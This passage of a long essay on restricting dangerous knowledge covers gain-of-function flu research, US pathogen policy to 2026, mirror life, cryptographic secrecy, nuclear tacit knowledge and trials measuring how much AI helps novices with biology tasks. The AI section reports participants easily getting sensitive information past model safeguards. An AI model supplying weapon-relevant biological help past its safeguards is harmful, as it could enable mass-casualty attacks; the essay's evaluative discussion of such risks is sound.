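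Both papers appeared in full by the end of June 2012. More than fourteen years later, nobody has publicly linked them to an attack. This suggests that the immediate fear was exaggerated, but it is weak evidence about a danger that might arise once in a century. Even perfect redaction would have come too late to reduce the risk of an accident, because both laboratories already had the viruses.

Flu researchers tried to address that risk themselves. In January 2012, 39 of them promised to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government announced new rules for research on dangerous pathogens the month after the halt ended. The rules moved the main decision from the journal editor to the funder, who could turn down an experiment before anyone did it.

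### How many deaths per laboratory-year?

In 2014, several accidents at American government laboratories made the risk harder to dismiss. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that a failure to kill anthrax bacteria had put dozens of its staff at risk. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus. The CDC also disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The recipients discovered the contamination after their chickens died.

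In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists already doing this work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue.

That year the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby tried to quantify the danger. They started with American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They then estimated how likely one infected worker was to start an outbreak that nobody could contain, and how many people it would kill. The figures in the table roughly match their result, on the assumption that a third of the world's seven billion people would catch the virus.

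| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker is infected | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that this infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths if there is a pandemic | 23 million | 1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | about 2,000 | about 1.4 million |

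The last row is an average over a very large number of imaginary years, nearly all with no deaths and a few with a catastrophe. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the same figures would imply a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a pandemic.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate of the yearly chance is more than three million times as high. Nearly all of the gap comes from their different estimates of the chance that the virus would infect a worker and then spread. They also disagreed about how lethal the virus might be, but that adds very little to the gap.

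Fouchier objected that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus and that his laboratory took more precautions than most. The first objection makes little difference. Even with no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 0.15 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Virus research accounted for only some of those years, so the upper limit for viruses alone is higher.

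His other precautions affect the calculation far more. They included protective equipment, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone who was exposed, and he lowered his estimate of the risk further for each one. Those reductions are reasonable only if the precautions fail independently. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But if one time in a thousand a worker doesn't know which virus is in the tube and skips all three, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. The CDC's contaminated flu sample was a mistake of this general kind.

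Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that Fouchier had little data to support the size of his reductions. In 2010, Toby Ord and colleagues had described a more general problem with very small estimates. The chance of a mistake in the calculation is much greater than one in 33 billion, so the result cannot justify that much confidence.

Their own estimate has weaknesses too. A well-run laboratory may be much safer than the average one, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The 60 per cent death rate at the top of their range comes from confirmed cases, which leave out many mild ones. It is also unclear whether a virus could keep that death rate while spreading as easily as ordinary flu. In 2016 Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy the NIH had hired to assess the research, concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often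 accidents would infect someone. The low estimate, 2,000 expected deaths a year from a single laboratory, is more believable than the high one but would still be hard to justify.

### Evidence from real outbreaks

Scientists have probably caused one global flu epidemic already. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mainly infected people in their mid-twenties or younger, who had little or no immunity to it, and by one estimate it killed about 700,000. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. It would have changed much more if it had been circulating since then, so it had very probably been stored in a freezer.

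Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, who study biosecurity, argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial that went wrong was a more likely explanation for the 1977 flu pandemic than a laboratory accident. The episode supports the claim that a virus from a research collection can cause a pandemic. But nobody had made the virus more dangerous, so it provides little evidence about gain-of-function experiments.

A 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing is clearer evidence of laboratory accidents. Researchers at a virology institute caught the virus at work and passed it to other people, one of whom died, before officials contained the outbreak. The American record of laboratory infections includes no viral infections, but the Beijing outbreak makes it hard to dismiss the record for that reason.

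The origin of COVID-19 could be much stronger evidence, but it is still unknown. Many of the earliest known patients lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan or had been there. Researchers later found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in samples from stalls where the virus was present. Many virologists think this points to infected animals. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have noticed more cases nearby because they were looking there.

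Wuhan also has one of the world's main centres for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 the centre's scientists and American colleagues proposed adding to such viruses a feature that the COVID-19 virus also has, but the American military agency they applied to refused to fund the work. Nobody has shown that the centre had the COVID-19 virus, or a close enough ancestor of it, before the outbreak. China has not released records that might settle the question.

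American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have favoured a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while several others have favoured a natural one. In June 2025 an expert group advising the WHO reported that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it requested.

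A laboratory origin would greatly strengthen the case for better biosafety, but it would not necessarily implicate gain-of-function research, since a worker might have caught a natural virus while collecting or growing it. A natural origin would show that animals remain a serious source of pandemics, which nobody disputes, but it would not change the risk of a future accident. The argument for restricting the most dangerous experiments therefore depends less on the virus's origin than the public debate suggests.

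### American rules from 2017 to 2026

The American government lifted its funding pause in December 2017, and a panel in the health department would review proposals likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. Surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The panel worked largely in private and reviewed only three projects in its first few years. Critics took the low number as evidence that officials were sending it too few proposals.

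COVID-19 increased pressure for change, partly because the United States had funded studies in Wuhan that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one behind the pandemic. The White House responded in May 2024 by requiring special review of more experiments, but dropped parts of a broader proposal that had alarmed scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules also replaced the vague term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

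People on both sides of the argument thought the 2024 policy was fairly good. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he wanted the government to publish more about the research it reviewed. Gronvall, who had warned against impeding useful work, also welcomed it.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter replacement and directing agencies to suspend potentially dangerous work in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought it was too vague, according to a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary. The government then missed its own deadlines. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

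The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it overcome vaccines or drugs, changing the hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might meet these conditions goes to a new independent review board, which should normally reply within 90 days.

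Earlier rules relied more on lists of named pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the new approach as based on an experiment's possible consequences. This makes sense in principle, because a harmless-looking microbe can become dangerous and a notorious one may pose little risk in a particular experiment. But scientists have to predict which consequences officials will consider significant. The policy's definition includes information hazards, so it combines the fear of accidents with the fear of publication. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for sensitive papers but does not require it.

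The policy is also confusing about benefits. According to its opening section, nobody should do dangerous research "in any circumstance", but reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the value of new medicines against the possible harm. Purely computational work, including the design of a new biological agent, is mostly exempt until someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

Lipsitch and Gronvall both preferred the 2024 policy to this one. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the new policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The same article reports that the government had suspended 40 projects in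 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so these suspensions are a strange result for a policy justified mainly by the risk of a pandemic.

Much still depends on how agencies apply the rules. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School, in a list of changes for its researchers with entries up to 16 November, still described the suspended NIH projects as waiting for that guidance.

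The government is also using a more targeted measure against misuse, screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Starting in July 2027, NIH-funded scientists must buy this material only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, under guidance the NIH issued on 13 November. Screening can stop a suspicious order without removing anything from journals, but it does not prevent accidents with legitimately obtained material.

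### What restriction costs

Virologists argue that pausing or banning this research leaves people less prepared for natural outbreaks. The microbiology society ASM (2026) supports oversight but thinks the 2026 policy defines the forbidden categories so broadly that it will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infectious disease experts make a similar case in Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

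The strongest examples come from vaccines and drugs. Researchers often need an animal that becomes ill to test whether a treatment works, and some human viruses do not infect ordinary mice well. Before COVID-19, scientists used a SARS virus adapted to mice to test remdesivir, which later became one of the first treatments for COVID-19. Adapting a virus to mice gives it a new function and a new host, though it does not necessarily make the virus more dangerous to people. The 2014 pause stopped some work of this kind on MERS until the NIH made exceptions.

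The benefit to surveillance is less certain. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their results would help health officials recognise bird flu strains that were becoming more dangerous to people, and officials do now look for some of the changes the two teams reported. Lipsitch has replied that the same change may have a different effect in another strain. Many countries also analyse too few samples, too slowly, for such a warning to lead to action. There is no well-documented case of these experiments preventing an outbreak, although such a case would be hard to recognise.

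These arguments favour a narrow restriction over a broad one. Adapting a virus to mice or testing an antibody can have large benefits with a fairly low risk of causing a pandemic. Making a deadly flu virus spread through the air would need much larger benefits to justify it, because even a small chance of release could outweigh years of useful results. The 2024 policy came closer to making this distinction, and the tuberculosis suspensions suggest that the order that displaced the policy made the distinction badly.

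### The warning against mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists asked others not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Natural amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are almost all left-handed, while natural sugars are right-handed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

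Early enthusiasts thought mirror life's separation from natural life would make it safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis imagined organisms that could work in industry without infecting natural life or catching its diseases. The 2024 warning was that the same separation could be dangerous, because immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the fear that mirror bacteria could then cause disease in people, animals and plants.

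CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists were behind the warning. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Like Berg's group in 1974, they were giving up work they might have done, so the warning is harder to explain by self-interest.

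Nobody can be sure how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have outer coats containing right-handed amino acids and that people can make antibodies against them. The immune system would therefore have some defence, but probably without the T cells that make many immune responses effective.

There is still time to decide, since scientists cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* think the technology is more than ten years away and would need a great deal of money. These obstacles also reduce the attention hazard of public warnings, because a malicious reader could not simply make mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, and then regulating the technologies that mirror bacteria would require.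 RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommended beginning work on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells and that two American funders promised not to fund attempts to make mirror organisms. The July 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating them. According to Huxiu, no government has yet passed a law against the research, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is sensible at this stage.

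The NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines once researchers had tested altered bacteria and found them less dangerous than feared. Mirror life has no equally safe final test, because the test would require making a living mirror bacterium, which might be impossible to contain. Scientists can study individual mirror molecules without that danger, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that these could lead to better medicines. At a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, Japanese researchers discussed possible drugs and materials as well as the risks. The hardest decision is where to stop research between useful mirror molecules and a living mirror cell, since some of the tools needed to make the molecules would also help someone build the cell.

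## How long restricted knowledge stays restricted

A familiar objection to any limit on research is that somebody else will eventually go past it. Joliot gave a version of this objection when he turned Szilard down in 1939. Opponents of the encryption rules gave another once anyone abroad could download PGP. The argument has two premises:

1. Other people will discover the restricted thing for themselves, or somebody will leak it.
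2. Once it is out, nobody can take it back.

Critics conclude that restriction achieves nothing.

The argument that restricting knowledge is pointless rests on two premises, that others will discover it independently and that secrets leak. Both have held up fairly well. Several outsiders got close to the secret of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and Soviet spies had the design of the first atomic bomb before World War II ended. But even if both premises are true, they show only that most secrets are temporary. The argument also assumes that delay is worthless, which people who make it seldom state or defend.

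A very short delay can help a lot if somebody uses the time. In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Attackers could have used it to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Kaminsky told the main software makers privately, and on 8 July they released fixes together. He asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them worked them out in less than two weeks, and attack programs were circulating within days.

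The software makers used several months of secrecy to prepare the repairs, and careful network operators installed them before the attacks began. The secrecy looks like a failure only if judged by those two weeks alone, though announcing the repairs probably helped experts guess what was wrong. The American atomic monopoly lasted far longer but produced no comparable defence.

### Two secrets in cryptography

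The head start gained from secrecy is usually hard to measure because nobody knows when outsiders would have made the same discovery. But in two cases in cryptography, outsiders later rediscovered what researchers had found in secret, and the dates of both discoveries eventually became public.

In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. The British mathematician James Ellis thought of the idea while working for GCHQ, Britain's agency for codes and interception. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that the armed forces of the 1960s struggled to manage huge numbers of secret keys, and that everyone, including him, thought this was unavoidable. Then he read about a wartime telephone system in which the recipient of a call added noise to the line and subtracted it at their own end. An eavesdropper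 would hear only noise, even though the callers had not agreed on a secret beforehand. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that it could.

His proof used impossibly large tables, and he left the search for a practical method to colleagues who knew more number theory. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973 that relied on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. Two months later, Malcolm Williamson set out a second method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), and he then thought of a simpler way for two people to agree on a key.

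| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Nearly six and a half years |
| A method using prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| A simple way to agree on a key | August 1976 or earlier | November 1976 | At least three months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

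The third head start was longer than three months, because Williamson thought of his simpler scheme long before he wrote it down. Diffie and Hellman published the same scheme that November. Diffie has accepted that the British discovered it independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

Britain seems to have gained very little from these years. The arithmetic was slow on the computers of the day, and GCHQ apparently made little use of the method. According to the journalist Steven Levy, Ellis later told Diffie that outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. The public probably did not lose much either, since few businesses in 1973 needed to exchange secret messages by computer.

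GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret until December 1997, about 21 years after outsiders had published the idea. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) notes that James Ellis had died a few days before the release. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ published his two original papers later still, to accompany its director's speech at MIT about government access to encryption. Ellis explained that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only after showing clearly that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". Because that is difficult to show, an agency following this rule will tend to keep secrets long after its head start has ended.

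Differential cryptanalysis is a way of breaking ciphers. An attacker gets the target to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. These patterns can reveal the key. IBM's researchers knew about the technique by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the American government's 56-bit standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept this secret after talks with the NSA. The company had concluded that explaining the design would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and that the United States would lose its advantage over other countries.

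The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They used it to break several ciphers, including one that a Japanese telephone company had introduced in 1987. Capable designers in 1987 were still making a mistake that IBM had learned to avoid 13 years earlier. This suggests that the secret was valuable to the NSA, although an eavesdropper can't always get a target to encrypt chosen messages, and the agency has not said what it read as a result. People who relied on the weaker ciphers had no way of knowing that they were less secure.

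The secrecy also damaged trust in the American standard. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain parts of the design, and some outside experts suspected a deliberate weakness. The unexplained parts made the cipher stronger, but explaining why would have revealed the technique.

The second secret probably lasted longer because far fewer outsiders were looking for it. Diffie and Hellman were working on a problem that interested many computer scientists, but hardly any academics in the 1970s studied how to break this kind of cipher. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that past head starts are a poor guide to future ones when the number of people working on a subject is growing quickly.

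### From a design to a bomb

The futility argument also assumes that people who obtain dangerous knowledge can use it. The Nth Country Experiment, which the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran from 1964 to 1967, tested part of this assumption. It began with three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and although one left early, the group designed a bomb from public sources. When they wanted to try an experiment, they described it on paper, and laboratory staff worked out what would have happened and told them.

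The physicists chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb because they thought designing the easier one would not prove enough. They finished their design after about three person-years of work, but they did not have to produce uranium or plutonium, or build anything. Experts also answered their questions about experiments, which a real team would have had to run.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that building a nuclear bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from a written account. American weapons designers they interviewed described relying on judgement that took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with good information about earlier bombs still found it hard to make their own. Britain took nearly six years from its decision in January 1947 to its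 first test, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

The British delay is weak evidence on its own, because Britain also had to build reactors and make plutonium with much less money than the Manhattan Project had. But later events partly supported MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion that nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented" if designers stopped working and trained nobody to replace them. They argued that a country that wanted the weapons again would have to rediscover part of the skill. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in 1989. Most of the people who had made it had left, the records were incomplete, and production took years to restart. Engineers eventually found that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not known, so even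 complete records of their knowledge would have omitted it.

### Why biological weapons programmes failed

Skill matters even more for biological weapons, because there is no close equivalent of enriched uranium to control. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the starting materials exist in nature, so skill is one of the main barriers for a novice.

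In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared the large Soviet and American programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that success depended on experienced people working together for years and talking freely about what went wrong, and that money, equipment and published science were not enough without this. Such collaboration was difficult in programmes hiding from the authorities, because they divided up the work and discouraged people from discussing it.

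The cult Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy and had several members with scientific training. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult had used a strain that was harmless to people. Its attempts to use botulinum toxin also failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of these failures on poor management, including leaders who valued loyalty above competence. The cult then had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least a dozen people.

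These cases show that owning the relevant books and equipment is very different from having a weapon, but they are less reassuring about a person who already has the skill. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for many years, which would mean that one expert did what a wealthy organisation could not. Ivins died before he could be tried, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not settle the matter.

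### Trials of AI assistance

If skill is the main barrier, restricting published methods may matter less than restricting anything that can teach the skill. AI models might teach it by answering a beginner's questions as they come up. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, notes that it was still unclear whether this ability would help a novice in a real laboratory.

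AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without biology training difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Some had up to 13 hours for a task. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored better alone than when novices used them. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

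The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

Carrying out a plan is harder. In Romero-Severson's pilot study, ten employees of Los Alamos who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The groups were far too small to show a reliable difference, and staff helped people who got stuck. An earlier version of the AI had repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons that the machines didn't have.

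The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that used safe substitutes to imitate the steps of recreating a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI but none in laboratory techniques. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

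| Share of participants who succeed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks: researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three core tasks: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four of them with AI. With so few successes, the trial probably would not have detected even a doubling of the odds. AI users got further on average, with more of them completing each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from modestly less likely to about 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated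 YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

Some people took the result as proof that tacit knowledge still protects the public. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found a different problem in one core task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as choosing correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been 41 rather than 21 per cent.

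The people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the practical stage, so 41 per cent may be too high. But bad advice from the models seems to explain a good part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Models' wrong answers will stop being a barrier much sooner than people's lack of hands-on training will.

A lack of practical skill may not be much of a barrier either. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The basic skills are also common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. The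 trial in Cambridge partly supports this argument, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells. But very few completed the whole sequence, and biology students have teachers and no need to hide what they are doing. Jia and Rodriguez both work with SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological attacks. SecureBio also took part in Zhang's study, which means that much of the case that the barrier is weak comes from one group.

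AI companies have started to treat the barrier to making weapons as partly gone. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about this. Restricting such a model keeps the knowledge restricted for less time if open-weight models follow a few months behind.

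Laboratory trials could show when the barrier falls, but METR warns that in-depth studies often do not fit companies' release schedules. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and by then all three companies whose models they tested had released newer ones.

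## When a restriction serves those who impose it

The people who know most about a danger are often the ones who would gain from restricting it. London's Stationers had a printing monopoly to protect, and critics now accuse AI companies of exaggerating risks to hold off rivals. Accusations like these usually combine three claims:

- The restrictor benefits from the restriction.
- The restrictor is insincere, and does not believe the reasons they give.
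- The restriction is unjustified.

Evidence that a restriction benefits those who impose it doesn't prove that it is unjustified or that they are insincere. General Groves hid the atomic bomb project from Congress partly because he feared for its funding, but he also had good reason to hide it from Germany. People can also be sincere and wrong about a restriction. The officials in Rome who tightened the rule on vernacular Bibles in 1596 probably thought they were saving souls, although the evidence against the rule was already strong.

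A restriction is self-serving when its scope, exemptions or duration are better explained by the gain to those who impose it than by the stated danger. Historians can test this by examining the rule itself, without knowing what officials privately believed. A single clause can be self-serving even when the rest of the rule is not. Fear of sedition may explain why Parliament licensed books in 1662, but it does not explain why peers' houses got special protection from searches.

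A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the people giving it gain from the restriction. The table uses invented numbers to show how much a warning should change an outsider's mind, starting from an even chance that the danger is real.

| Who gives the warning | Chance they warn if the danger is real | Chance they warn if it is not | Chance the danger is real, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
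| Someone with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Someone who gains from a restriction | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Someone who would warn whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Someone who loses from a restriction | 60% | 2% | 97% |

If an outsider thinks a danger is 50 per cent likely to be real, a warning from someone who would give it either way should leave that estimate at 50 per cent. The warning is not evidence for or against the danger, so the outsider needs other evidence. People who would lose from a restriction may keep quiet about a real danger, but they are very believable when they do warn of one. Paul Berg's group was in that position in 1974, when it asked for a halt to its own experiments.

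Opponents of a restriction can have interests too. American software companies were losing foreign sales when they complained about the export controls on encryption. Their complaints deserved similar skepticism, though they turned out to be largely right.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere and self-interested people often support the same rule. In the 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle used the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

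Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission and had earlier reviewed regulations for the White House. He had expected officials to be writing costly rules because they did not understand economics. But many understood it quite well, and some companies feared he would succeed in abolishing rules that cost them money. He concluded that companies often want protection from competition and are most likely to get it when the public is already worried about a real problem, such as alcohol.

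The theory helps explain why a rule passes and lasts, but it cannot show whether Sunday drinking does enough harm to justify the law. The details of a rule reveal more about who influenced it, because the two groups want different details. For example, a Baptist would want the police to arrest bootleggers, so a law that closed the bars but left bootleggers alone would suggest that the bootleggers had helped shape it.

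Yandle himself called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it is easy to overuse, since almost every rule benefits somebody. One person can also fill both roles, as when an official honestly believes that secrecy protects the country and also finds that it protects their own department.

### The memorandum of April 1947

Some of the clearest evidence of self-serving secrecy comes from the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme in January 1947. Doctors working for the wartime bomb project had injected plutonium into hospital patients. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because the existing rules allowed it.

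The new commission refused. According to *The AEC's Reaction*, part of a federal inquiry in the 1990s by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, an officer warned that the report could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". He thought the doctors had probably obtained the patients' consent, but the report did not state this.

On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general policy. His memorandum told officials to classify as "secret", and not release, any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994) reported on the memorandum when the inquiry made it public.

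Later that year the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required doctors running new experiments to have a reasonable hope of helping the patient and to obtain informed consent in writing. The commission also used these conditions, which were meant to protect patients, to decide which older reports it could release. None of the seventeen plutonium injections before Wilson's letters met the conditions, so the reports on them stayed secret. A fuller report, begun in 1950, became the basis for many plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

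According to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, officials were meanwhile saying publicly that secrecy should be limited to national security. The Atomic Energy Commission even denied experimenting on people while one of its own divisions was advertising the success of such research, and the committee could not determine why.

These records are unusually good evidence because officials explained their reasons to one another in writing at the time. But the records do not prove that everyone involved was insincere. The *ACHRE Report* suggests in a footnote that some officials may have thought bad publicity would endanger national security. Haywood may have believed this, but the policy was still self-serving, because fear of lawsuits explains its scope much better than fear of the Soviet Union does. It was also unjustified, because it kept information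 from patients and their families who might have had a claim against the government.

### The accident report in *Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge then ordered the government to let him read the report himself. When it refused, he awarded the widows $225,000.

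The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1953, six to three. Vinson (1953), in *United States v. Reynolds*, wrote that judges could not leave such decisions to "the caprice of executive officers". But he held that if the circumstances showed a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone. The justices decided the case without seeing the report, and the widows later settled for $170,000.

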